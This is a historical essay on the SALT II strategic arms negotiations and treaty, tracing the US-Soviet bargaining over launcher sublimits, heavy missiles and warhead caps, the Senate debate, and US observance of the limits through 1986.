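Carter met both conditions the next morning. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), the Soviet account of the meeting, shows that he did so reluctantly. He told Gromyko that the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its SS-18s faster than Washington had expected, which strengthened its ability to strike first, and that American cruise missiles were too slow for a first strike. Gromyko answered with a wartime saying that there was no land behind the Volga to retreat to. Carter then said he was ready to leave heavy missiles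 aside. The Soviet Union could keep 308 of them, as under the Interim Agreement, within the limit of 820 and with no separate limit on how many had MIRVs.

Gromyko claimed that at Vladivostok the Soviet Union had won the right to put MIRVs on its heavy missiles in exchange for letting the United States leave its forward-based forces out of the agreement. Those forces were still in place, so he saw no reason to change the Soviet position. The American transcript from 1974 complicates his account, since Ford had tried to trade a limit on heavy missiles for one on air-launched missiles. But Moscow had dropped its demand about the bases at the same meeting, so Gromyko understandably connected the two.

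Vance thought the limit of 820 on all MIRVed ICBMs was a good substitute for the limit of 150 on heavy missiles. He told senators in November that it was at least as useful, and possibly more so, in testimony later made public in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). His view has some merit, since a limit on the SS-18 alone would have left Moscow free to build more SS-19s.

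But the number was much looser than the one Carter had asked for in March. With 308 SS-18s, the Soviet Union could have almost three warheads for each of the 1,054 American silos, not counting those on its SS-19s. Vance admitted that the agreement might not stop the Soviet Union from eventually gaining the ability to destroy the Minuteman force, but he doubted that Soviet leaders would try, because American submarines and bombers would survive.

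The numerical limits proposed in March would not have removed the threat to silos either. At ten warheads each, 150 SS-18s could carry 1,500, and the other 400 missiles would have needed only two each to bring the total above two warheads per silo. The restrictions on testing and modification probably mattered more, because they might have delayed Soviet missiles from becoming accurate enough to attack silos. Vance told the senators that such restrictions would slow the Soviet Union down.

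### The gap of 120

The limit of 1,320 agreed at Vladivostok had applied only to MIRVed missiles. Carter then agreed to count cruise-missile bombers under it too, so once the United States had filled the spare places in its programme, it would have to give up a MIRVed missile for each additional bomber. To compensate, he proposed that MIRVed missiles take up no more than 1,200 of the 1,320 places, which left 120 that only those bombers could fill. Each side could divide the 1,200 between land and sea as it liked, with no more than 820 on land.

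The Office of the Historian's record of 27 September contains Carter's fullest defence of the 120 places for bombers with cruise missiles. He said the agreement set equal limits on everything except very large missiles, where the Soviet Union had a significant advantage, and that the 120 places balanced this advantage. He said the Soviet Union could use them too if it chose to build such bombers, but Congress and the public needed to see a general balance. He added that he would have liked to ask for 1,100.

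The new limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles stopped the Soviet Union, which had no cruise-missile bombers, from using the last 120 of its 1,320 permitted MIRVed systems for missiles. Both sides were still allowed 1,320 systems, but Moscow could have only 1,200 unless it built a force of cruise-missile bombers. The new limit did not allow the United States any extra bombers, because under the 1,320 limit either side could already have 120 cruise-missile bombers, or 500, by deploying fewer missiles.

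The allowance for 120 bombers with cruise missiles was partly symbolic as a balance for the 308 Soviet SS-18 heavy missiles. With the planned 12 to 20 cruise missiles each, the bombers would carry 1,440 to 2,400 in total, compared with about 3,080 warheads on the SS-18s. According to Carter, the two weapons served different purposes, since only the SS-18 was fast enough for a first strike.

On 23 September Gromyko said his first impression was that the American ideas were meant to gain one-sided advantages. Four days later, after consulting Moscow, he accepted the principle of a separate limit on MIRVed missiles but set it at 1,250, which would have left 70 places that only bombers could fill. Carter said that if Moscow accepted 1,200, the two sides could quickly settle their differences over testing new missiles. Gromyko had nothing further to offer on the number.

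Carter wanted to be certain about the heavy missiles before Gromyko left. He asked whether the limit of 308 still applied. Gromyko said it did, and that heavy missiles would also count toward the 820 and the 1,250. When Carter asked whether there would be three sublimits, Gromyko explained the other two again. Carter asked once more about the 308, and Gromyko replied, "Absolutely, no question about it." Both men accepted the limit, but Gromyko regarded it as left over from 1972, while Carter wanted it listed beside the new limits, perhaps because it was all that remained of his attempt to restrict the SS-18 by name.

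The overall total was the least contentious number. Carter had asked for 2,160, 10 percent below the Vladivostok ceiling, while Gromyko held to 2,250 and described even that as somewhat painful. On 23 September Carter denied that the reduction was a concession to the United States, because it applied to both countries. But Gromyko had the stronger argument, because the United States had only about 2,150 delivery vehicles and would not have to scrap any to meet a limit of 2,250. Vance told the senators that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 300 and that American programmes could go ahead as planned.

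### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaisk

A limit on MIRVed launchers requires knowing what is inside a silo, which a limit on all delivery vehicles does not. Counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as MIRVed solved part of this problem, but it left open what to do when a silo of a kind built for one type of missile might contain another.

The launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, were difficult to count. Iklé explained the problem to Kissinger in the autumn of 1976 in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. The fields had 180 launchers between them, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11, which did not carry MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators said that most of the missiles there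 had no MIRVs. They were willing to count all launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 elsewhere toward the 1,320 limit, but wanted these two fields treated as a special case.

A lower limit made the exception more valuable, because the 180 launchers were about 14 percent of 1,320 but 22 percent of 820. If more than half held SS-11s, counting all 180 would fill over 90 of the Soviet Union's places for MIRVed ICBMs with missiles that had no MIRVs. But if Washington left out the launchers with SS-11s, the Soviet Union could later put SS-19s in them, and American satellites might not be able to show that it had.

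Gromyko told Carter on 27 September that the Americans had contrived the issue, since satellites could tell MIRVed launchers from others by their visible features. This argument hurt his case, because all 180 launchers looked like SS-19 launchers to American analysts. He then gave way and agreed to count all of them within the limit of 820. He called the decision quite painful and asked Carter to appreciate what it had meant for the Soviet Union.

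He also said that Moscow had made the decision in light of Carter's assurance that there would be no limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. Carter's retreat from the limit of 150 had therefore helped secure both the number 820 and a strict rule for what counted toward it. Moscow's loss was real but not permanent, because the 180 silos now counted as MIRVed whatever was in them, and the Soviet Union could put SS-19s in all of them without using any more of its allowance.

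A similar problem came up over missiles that neither side had yet tested. Carter wanted to ban all new ICBMs, while Gromyko would ban only those with MIRVs. Carter objected that a country could test a new missile without MIRVs and install proven ones afterwards. Gromyko asked since when the United States had been technically underdeveloped, and they left the matter to their experts. Carter then gave Gromyko a set of models comparing Soviet and American missiles and pointed out the SS-18. Gromyko pointed at the American Titan and said it was the most terrifying, because the Soviet missiles had only letters and numbers for names.

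### Moscow accepts 1,200

The disagreement over whether to allow 1,200 or 1,250 MIRVed missiles lasted nearly seven months. On 20 April 1978, after a private meeting in Moscow, Vance reported that Gromyko would accept 1,200 if the United States accepted a total of 2,250 delivery vehicles (*Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*). Washington would drop its request to cut another 90 delivery vehicles, and Moscow would give up 50 MIRVed missiles.

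Neither side lost much. The United States was already below 2,250, so the higher total only let the Soviet Union keep 90 more weapons, most likely old ones. The Soviet Union gave up the right to build well over the 1,000 or so MIRVed missiles that Kissinger had expected it to build. Vance recommended that Carter accept, provided that the reductions began on 1 January 1980 and ended within the year.

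In a second telegram the next day, Vance wrote that Gromyko had repeated the offer but said dismantling the extra weapons would take at least 18 months. Both men insisted that no part of the agreement was settled until all of it was, and Gromyko warned that his government would publicly correct any American press report that suggested otherwise. Even so, the four main numbers Gromyko offered in April 1978 (2,250, 1,320, 1,200 and 820) appear unchanged in the treaty Carter and Brezhnev signed fourteen months later.

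Gromyko had been bargaining over these numbers since the previous September, but on 20 April he seemed unsure how they worked. He asked whether each side would have to build up to the various levels. Vance told Washington that he had "finally straightened him out".

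## What SALT II said and how its limits fitted together

The agreement that Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna had three parts. The treaty was to last until the end of 1985. A protocol set bans, due to expire at the end of 1981, on weapons whose long-term treatment the two sides had not settled. A joint statement listed aims for the next round of talks. They also signed a set of agreed statements and common understandings, which define the treaty's terms and take up more space than its articles. The main numbers are in Articles III and V, but how tightly they constrained either side depended largely on those definitions.

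### Four limits, one inside another

Article III set an aggregate ceiling for each side of 2,400 delivery vehicles when the treaty entered into force and 2,250 from the start of 1981. Article XI gave each side three to six months, depending on the kind of weapon, to dismantle anything above 2,400, and until the end of 1981 to come down to 2,250. In April 1978 Vance had wanted the cut to 2,250 finished by the end of 1980, so the treaty gave Moscow an extra year.

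Article V, in the text published by the American Presidency Project, set three sublimits inside that ceiling:

- no more than 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, counted together
- within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles
- within the 1,200, no more than 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs

"Long-range" here means more than 600 kilometres. Let I be the number of launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, S the number for MIRVed SLBMs, and C the number of bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Let N be the number of all other delivery vehicles, mainly single-warhead missiles and bombers without such cruise missiles. The limits from 1981 are then:

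- I ≤ 820
- I + S ≤ 1,200
- I + S + C ≤ 1,320
- I + S + C + N ≤ 2,250

A government that filled each limit, starting with the narrowest, would have 820 MIRVed ICBMs, 380 MIRVed SLBMs, 120 bombers with cruise missiles and 930 other weapons. It could replace any of these with weapons of a less restricted kind.

The treaty also covered ballistic missiles launched from aircraft. Neither side had any, so the inequalities omit them, but the rule for them settled the dispute over the note of December 1974. Each air-launched ballistic missile would have counted as one delivery vehicle, while a bomber with cruise missiles counted once, however many it carried. Twenty missiles on one aircraft would therefore have counted as 20 delivery vehicles if they were ballistic and as one if they were cruise missiles. The United States had restored the word "ballistic", but in exchange it had to count its cruise-missile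 bombers under the 1,320 limit.

Freedom to mix appears in two clauses with almost the same wording. Article III(3) covers the overall total and Article V(5) covers the three sublimits, and both give each party "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates". Both make this right subject to the rest of the treaty, including Article IV, which prohibited either side from building more fixed ICBM launchers or relocating existing ones. A government could therefore move weapons from silos to submarines or bombers, but it could not add silos. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had allowed exchanges in the same direction.

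The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,398, and nothing in the composition clauses allowed the United States to close that gap by building more. Mobile launchers offered a possible way around the ban on new silos. The protocol prohibited deploying them until the end of 1981, but after that they would have counted under the same limits as silos, unless the two sides agreed to keep them banned.

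### Headroom on the day of signing

Each government declared its forces on 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the declarations, from which the totals here follow.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which MIRVed | 550 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which MIRVed | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
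| of which equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 3 | 0 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The headroom is each limit minus these holdings. Where it is negative, the government would have had to scrap that many weapons.

| Limit | US holdings | US headroom | Soviet holdings | Soviet headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 820 MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 270 | 608 | 212 |
| 1,200 MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 154 | 752 | 448 |
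| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,049 | 271 | 752 | 568 |
| 2,400 delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 117 | 2,504 | −104 |
| 2,250 delivery vehicles | 2,283 | −33 | 2,504 | −254 |

Both sides were above the final ceiling but below every sublimit. They could grow toward the sublimits while their totals fell, because replacing a single-warhead missile with a MIRVed one does not increase the number of delivery vehicles.

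The Soviet Union, for example, could scrap 254 old weapons, put MIRVed missiles in 212 more of its silos and replace 236 submarine missiles with MIRVed ones. Its total number of weapons would fall by a tenth. But if every weapon it scrapped or replaced carried one warhead, and the new silo missiles were SS-19s with six warheads each and the new submarine missiles had seven each, it would end up with about 2,200 more warheads.

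If the two countries had added more MIRVed ICBMs, they would have reached different limits first. The United States could have added only 154 before reaching the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles in all, because it already had so many at sea. It would then have had 704 on land, still below the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs. The Soviet Union could have added 212 before reaching 820, which would have left room for 236 more MIRVed submarine missiles.

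At its recent pace, the Soviet Union would have reached the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs in the second half of 1983, more than two years before the treaty expired. The two sides agreed that it had 576 MIRVed ICBMs and 128 MIRVed SLBMs on 1 November 1978, and it added 32 MIRVed ICBMs and 16 MIRVed SLBMs in less than eight months after that. If it had stopped at 820 MIRVed ICBMs but kept adding MIRVed SLBMs at the same pace, it would have had about 1,130 MIRVed missiles of both kinds by the end of 1985, still below the limit of 1,200.

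### What went into the totals

The American total of 2,283 is higher than the roughly 2,150 that Vance had given Dobrynin in 1977, probably because it included old B-52 bombers. Article VI applied the limits to weapons in storage, in reserve or mothballed as well as to those in service, so a stored bomber counted the same as one on alert. Under the treaty's count, the United States had to dispose of 33 delivery vehicles, though it could choose ones it had already stopped using.

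Other rules kept some launchers and aircraft out of the totals. A common understanding excluded 177 partly dismantled American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles. With them, the American total would have been 2,460, above even the first ceiling. The Soviet Union could leave out 31 Myasishchev aircraft used as tankers if, within six months, it gave them visible features showing that they could not serve as heavy bombers. Test and training launchers also did not count, but neither side could increase their number by 15 percent or more, or convert them for operational use.

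The largest exclusion was the Backfire. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the aircraft was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling it in flight. He also promised not to raise its production rate and confirmed that this would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it declared. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty. They limited the Backfire's range and production, but the aircraft did not count toward the Soviet ceiling.

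### Exchanging missiles for bombers

Under the combined limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles, a country that deployed all 820 of the MIRVed ICBMs it was allowed could have 380 on submarines. The United States had 496 MIRVed submarine missiles, so it would have had to give up 116 to deploy all 820 ICBMs. The Soviet Union had fewer than 190 at sea. The Federation of American Scientists later pointed out that a new Trident submarine would take the United States over the combined limit in 1985.

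Although only 120 places were reserved for cruise-missile bombers, a side could have more of them, because each MIRVed missile it had below the limit of 1,200 made room for another bomber. The United States declared 1,046 MIRVed missiles in June 1979, which left room for 274 such bombers. With 1,000 missiles, it could have had 320.

The exchange favoured bombers in number of weapons. A Minuteman III carried three warheads, while an agreed statement allowed up to 20 long-range cruise missiles on each B-52, B-1 or existing Soviet heavy bomber. Retiring 100 Minuteman IIIs would have removed 300 US warheads and made room for 100 bombers carrying up to 2,000 cruise missiles. But the cruise missiles would have taken hours to arrive and would have had to get past Soviet air defences.

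Future types of bomber could have carried more than 20, because Article IV limited only the average, to 28 cruise missiles per bomber across all bombers equipped to carry them. A country with 60 B-52s carrying 20 each could have added 60 new aircraft carrying 36 each. To calculate the average, the two sides would have counted every aircraft as carrying the largest load for which any bomber of its type was equipped, even if it actually carried fewer missiles.

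### One test made a whole type count

Under the counting rule agreed earlier in the talks, if a missile type had been tested even once with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. The four Soviet types on the list, the SS-17, SS-18, SS-19 and the submarine-launched SS-N-18, had all flown both with MIRVs and with a single warhead.

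If a launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted under the sublimits, except those used for testing and training. The agreed statements specified that the sublimits covered all the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, as Gromyko had conceded in 1977.

The rule was strict but gave a government little reward for restraint. An SS-18 with one large warhead counted the same under all three sublimits as an SS-18 with ten, so Moscow had a strong reason to deploy the ten-warhead version. Counting actual warheads would have avoided this, but inspectors would have had to look inside the missiles.

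The two sides agreed that if silos were built or substantially altered after the treaty entered into force, those for MIRVed missiles would have to look different from the outside than those for single-warhead missiles. A government could then have kept single-warhead missiles in new kinds of launcher without those launchers counting toward the MIRV limit.

Bombers got this kind of leniency from the beginning. The agreed statements let existing bombers without cruise missiles stay outside the 1,320 sublimit if an externally visible difference distinguished them from those with cruise missiles. For future types, the difference had to show that the aircraft could not perform the mission of a cruise-missile bomber. Under a strict type rule, equipping a few B-52s for cruise missiles would have made every B-52 count. Nearly all of the 573 American heavy bombers were B-52s, and adding them to 1,046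 MIRVed missiles would have given about 1,600, some 300 over the sublimit. The easier test for existing bombers mattered mainly to the United States, since the Soviet Union had no cruise-missile bombers.

The SS-16, a light Soviet ICBM, appeared to share several components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit. The United States sought a ban on the SS-16 because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, telling the two deployments apart would have been very difficult. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to make its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device that aimed the reentry vehicle.

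### A limit on heavy missiles without a number

Article V contains no limit on heavy missiles. The number 308, which Gromyko had confirmed to Carter, appears nowhere in the treaty, and the data that the two sides exchanged had no separate line for heavy missiles. Their number stayed fixed because a set of bans ruled out the ways of adding to it:

- neither side could build or relocate fixed ICBM launchers
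- neither could convert a launcher for a light missile, or for an older type deployed before 1964, to hold a modern heavy missile
- neither could put heavy missiles on mobile launchers
- neither could build a submarine-launched or air-launched ballistic missile heavier than the heaviest light ICBM, the SS-19

The bans on new silos and on conversion came almost word for word from the Interim Agreement, whose text the National Academies reproduces. An American explanation of that agreement, available from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), describes the conversion ban as a way to prevent the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9. By 1979 the ban also prevented their replacement with the SS-18.

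These bans applied equally to both governments but left them with very unequal rights. The Soviet Union could keep its 308 modern heavy missiles, while the United States had none and could not build any. Schlafly, a conservative opponent of the treaty, pointed this out in a 1979 newspaper column, *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*. A sublimit of 308 for each side would have given Washington an equal right on paper, which Senator Jackson generally wanted. It might also have seemed to encourage an American heavy missile, though the United States had no programme to build one.

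A ban also makes reductions harder to reverse than a numerical limit does. If the Soviet Union had converted an SS-18 silo for a light missile, it could not have converted it back. Under a limit of 308, it could have done so whenever it was below the limit. START I later set a numerical limit instead, allowing each side 154 deployed heavy ICBMs under Article II of the US State Department's *START Treaty*.

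The treaty also restricted how missiles could change. No ICBM could exceed the SS-18 in launch-weight or throw-weight, and Article IV allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from those of types already tested by 1 May 1979. A change in the number of stages or from liquid to solid fuel also made it new. The comparison was always with the missiles of 1979, so a government could not turn one type into another through a series of 5 percent steps.

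Accuracy was not on this list, so the Soviet Union could give the SS-18 a better guidance system without making it a new type, provided the missile's size stayed nearly the same. The treaty also left out the annual limit on test flights that Carter had proposed in March 1977, which might have slowed such improvements.

SALT II replaced the Interim Agreement's disputed rule on silo dimensions with a limit on volume. A silo's internal volume could grow by no more than 32 percent, the same increase as making a cylinder 15 percent wider without making it deeper (1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32). Each government could divide the increase between width and depth, for example by making a silo 32 percent deeper at the same width, or 10 percent wider and 9 percent deeper. The increase was measured from the silo's size in May 1972, or when it became operational if that was later, so any enlargement since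 then used up part of the allowance. Letting each side trade width for depth, a small freedom to mix within the silo, answered the complaint about depth that Brezhnev had made at Vladivostok.

### Warheads per missile

The sublimits counted launchers, so Article IV separately capped the warheads on each missile. It limited each existing ICBM type to the most warheads it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. It also allowed no more than 14 warheads on any submarine-launched missile and ten on each side's one new ICBM type.

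| Missile | Most warheads allowed |
|---|---|
| SS-18 (Soviet heavy ICBM) | 10 |
| SS-19 (Soviet light ICBM) | 6 |
| SS-17 (Soviet light ICBM) | 4 |
| Minuteman III (US light ICBM) | 3 |
| One new light ICBM for each side | 10 |
| Any SLBM | 14 |

The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three, and it promised in a common understanding to stay at three. It thereby gave up the right to put four more warheads on each of 550 missiles, or 2,200 in all. The cap of 14 warheads on each submarine missile was also based on American tests of the Poseidon, which normally carried ten.

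The warhead caps mattered most for the SS-18 because of its large throw-weight. The SS-19 carried six warheads with a throw-weight of about 7,000 pounds, or just under 1,200 pounds per warhead. At the same ratio, a missile with a throw-weight of 15,000 to 20,000 pounds could carry 13 to 17. By this rough estimate, limiting the SS-18 to ten warheads prevented the Soviet Union from adding about 900 to 2,200 warheads to its 308 heavy missiles. Carter's proposed limit of 150 heavy missiles would have removed 1,580 warheads, near the middle of that range, so the two measures had broadly similar value.

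Several agreed statements closed loopholes in the caps. A MIRVed missile manoeuvres before it releases each warhead, and a government could have practised extra manoeuvres without releasing anything, so the number of release manoeuvres in a test could not exceed the missile's warhead cap. Neither side could fit an existing MIRVed ICBM with warheads lighter than the lightest already flown on that type of missile, since lighter warheads would have left room for more of them. If a single-warhead ICBM had a device for aiming its warhead, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a government could not deploy a missile with spare capacity and add warheads later.

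The treaty set no total for warheads, but the launcher limits and the caps together imply one. With existing missile types, the Soviet Union would have had the most warheads on MIRVed ICBMs by keeping all 308 SS-18s and filling the other 512 places with SS-19s:

308 × 10 + 512 × 6 = 3,080 + 3,072 = 6,152

That is almost six warheads for every American silo. Each SS-17 in place of an SS-19 would have lowered the figure by two.

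Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, had told graduates of the Naval Academy that SALT II limited the number of warheads the Soviet Union could aim at American forces. Schlafly spent a week telephoning the Pentagon to find out the number. The treaty did set a limit, but readers had to calculate it. She arrived at 6,152, and a Pentagon official later confirmed "about 6,000".

Her comparison with 1,650 American warheads was less fair, because it set the most the Soviet Union could build against what the United States already had on its 550 Minuteman IIIs. The United States could also have deployed a new light ICBM with ten warheads. Adding 154 of those, without giving up any submarine missiles, would have brought the American figure to 3,190.

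The legal maximum was higher than 6,152. The Soviet Union could have reached 8,200 by filling the 512 places with its own new ten-warhead missile, and the United States could have reached the same total with 820 new missiles. Neither country was likely to do so by the end of 1985.

Even 6,152 was a high limit. The Soviet Union could also have kept 578 single-warhead ICBMs, for a total of 6,730 ICBM warheads. The Congressional Budget Office had projected 6,654 for a Soviet force with no treaty, although that force had more delivery vehicles than SALT II allowed. In March 1979 the Federation of American Scientists argued for phasing out MIRVed ICBMs and banning their flight tests, to remove the incentive to strike first. This would have lowered the innermost limit from 820 to zero and required both governments to give up missiles they already had, instead of forgoing ones they might build.

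## The Senate debate and life under the limits, 1979 to 1986

SALT II needed 67 of the Senate's 100 votes. In April 1979, two months before the signing, the Democratic whip, Alan Cranston, counted likely votes. Time magazine reported that he found 40 senators strongly in favour, ten leaning that way, 30 opposed or likely to be, and 20 undecided. Even if Carter kept all 50 senators who favoured the treaty or leaned that way, he would still need 17 of the 20 undecided. Cranston thought Henry Jackson's support would decide the outcome, but Jackson was already making speeches against the treaty.

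### The case against the treaty

The critics objected first to the 308 heavy missiles that only the Soviet Union could keep, and they saw nothing in the treaty that made up for them. They also thought the sublimits, which allowed more than 6,000 warheads on Soviet MIRVed ICBMs, were too high to protect American silos.

*SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (Barlow, 1979) collected statements from both camps for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator and the treaty's best-known opponent, complained that the treaty limited the wrong things at levels too high to matter. He forecast that Soviet warheads would double between the start of 1978 and the end of 1985, while American warheads would rise by half. He also expected the Soviet ability to destroy silos and other hardened targets to grow tenfold and the American ability fourfold.

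Official projections were at least as alarming. Podvig cites a 1978 intelligence estimate that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American ICBMs in silos would survive a Soviet attack with two warheads aimed at each silo, while about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos would survive a similar American attack.

Nitze worried more about a crisis than about an attack. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought American leaders would eventually have to back down, and that Soviet leaders who expected this would take more risks in places such as the Middle East. The reasoning was that after losing its ICBMs, the United States could not destroy the remaining Soviet silos. It could still destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities with its remaining missiles, so a president might not retaliate.

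This argument held only if Soviet leaders would trust an untested attack and assume that a president would do nothing afterwards. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the surviving forces could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. Podvig calculated that American intelligence had credited the Soviet Union with an ability to destroy silos that it only barely reached a decade later, in 1991.

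The Soviet answer, which Gromyko had given Carter in 1977, was that the heavy missiles offset American forces near Soviet borders. Those forces, like British and French nuclear weapons, did not count toward the totals. This was a reasonable reply to the charge that the treaty was unequal, but it did not make American silos any safer.

### Forecasts without a treaty

Carter's officials argued that the Soviet force would be larger still without the limits. George Seignious, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Cyrus Vance gave estimates for 1985. John Lehman, a critic who later became Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, thought the treaty would make little difference. The table compares their forecasts, all from Barlow's collection.

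| Soviet force in 1985 | Treaty limit | Without a treaty, according to officials | Without a treaty, according to Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | more than 1,100 | no more than 900 |
| All MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | up to 1,700 | no more than about 1,200 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,250 | 3,000 | about 2,450 to 2,550 |

If Lehman was right, the limit of 1,200 would block no missiles and the limit of 820 would block at most 80. The reduction in the total would remove only 200 to 300 old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles. If the officials were right, the limit of 1,200 alone would block as many as 500 MIRVed missiles. Vance also expected several thousand more Soviet warheads and bombs without the treaty.

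Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told senators that planned American strategic forces would cost about $50 billion from 1980 to 1985 with the treaty, and $60 billion to $80 billion if the United States had to match a Soviet build-up without it. The estimate's accuracy depended on a forecast of Soviet forces, and opponents considered such savings fanciful.

Without the caps on warheads per missile, the Soviet Union could also have put more warheads on the missiles it already had. Podvig found in Soviet archives that before the treaty, Moscow had considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with as many as 18. The treaty capped the two missiles at ten and six. With 38 warheads on each of its 308 heavy missiles, the Soviet Union would have had 11,704 on those alone. Podvig calls the cap a successful case of arms control but adds that Moscow may have dropped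 the designs because they were impractical. Even so, this evidence supports the administration's side better than anything it could show the Senate in 1979.

### Observing an unratified treaty

The Senate never voted on the treaty. Some potential supporters, such as John Glenn of Ohio, doubted that the United States could verify compliance after losing the bases in Iran from which the CIA had monitored Soviet missile tests. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Reagan later said it had been heading for defeat anyway. Cranston's count makes this plausible, though he made it before the signing and the hearings. The Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty either, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

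Carter and Brezhnev nevertheless each promised to observe the treaty if the other side did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

Despite these promises, the Soviet Union did not cut its force to 2,250 delivery vehicles. It had declared 2,504 in 1979, and the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* still put the total above 2,500 in 1986. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting* records Kenneth Adelman, then head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, telling a White House meeting in March 1986 that Moscow was over the limit by about two Poseidon submarines' worth, or 32 launchers. He must have been measuring from about 2,504,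 since the excess over 2,250 was more than 250. John Whitehead, the deputy Secretary of State, replied that the Soviets had shown restraint on the numbers. Both men had a point, because the Soviet Union was keeping to the sublimits while its total stayed near its 1979 level.

### Old submarines for new ones

The limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles first forced a choice on the United States in 1985. The Navy was adding Trident submarines, which had 24 missile tubes each, to a fleet of Poseidon submarines, which had 16 each. The table starts from the forces that the United States declared in 1979 and assumes no other changes. Its last column is 1,320 minus the number of MIRVed missiles.

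| | MIRVed missiles | Places left for cruise-missile bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Declared in June 1979 | 1,046 | 274 |
| After six Tridents | 1,190 | 130 |
| After the seventh Trident | 1,214 | 106 |
| After dismantling one Poseidon | 1,198 | 122 |
| After the eighth Trident | 1,222 | 98 |
| After dismantling two more Poseidons | 1,190 | 130 |

The seventh Trident submarine, the *Alaska*, would have put the United States 14 missiles over the limit, and dismantling one Poseidon submarine was just enough to offset the excess. The eighth, the *Nevada*, required dismantling two.

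Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to keep making these exchanges. At a meeting on 3 June 1985, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger said the Soviet Union could add 7,000 warheads within the limits. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to keep the limits because the Soviet Union had open production lines and a proven mobile ICBM, and so could expand faster without them. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that keeping or removing old Poseidons and Minuteman IIIs would make little difference to the outcome of a war, as long as the planned new weapons arrived.

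A week later, Reagan announced that the Navy would dismantle a Poseidon submarine when the seventh Trident went to sea (Reagan Library, 1985). By September, dismantling of the *Sam Rayburn* had begun at Charleston, South Carolina (*U.S. Dismantling Sub to Comply With Pacts*, Los Angeles Times, 1985).

The *Sam Rayburn*'s roughly 160 warheads were no use against silos, so the United States gave up little by losing them. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Reagan's national security adviser wrote in 1986 that the next two submarines in line had worn-out reactor cores and that the Navy had long planned to retire them. Overhauling each would have cost $167 million, while dismantling it would cost $20 million to $22 million. Reagan had the Navy dismantle both, but said he would have kept them if he had thought the overhaul worth the money.

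Weinberger's department proposed replacing 50 single-warhead Minuteman IIs with Minuteman IIIs from storage, for a net gain of 100 warheads. This would have conflicted with the sublimits by bringing the number of MIRVed missiles to 1,240 after the two Poseidons were gone. Admiral William Crowe, Vessey's successor, said it offered the greatest military return of the options, and Reagan liked the idea of using missiles that were already paid for. Whitehead pointed out that 100 warheads would add little to an American force of 7,000. When Reagan announced in May 1986 that he would stop observing the limits, he did not include the replacement, so the limits were probably not the only obstacle to it.

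### The 131st bomber

The United States had 1,190 MIRVed missiles, which left room for 130 cruise-missile bombers under the limit of 1,320. The Air Force was due to finish its 131st late in 1986, and this time no submarine was near the end of its service life. Poindexter told Reagan that staying within the limit would mean delaying conversions, retiring bombers already converted, or giving up one Minuteman III for each new bomber. Dismantling another Poseidon submarine would have made room for 16 bombers, but the Navy planned to overhaul the next submarines and keep them into the 1990s.

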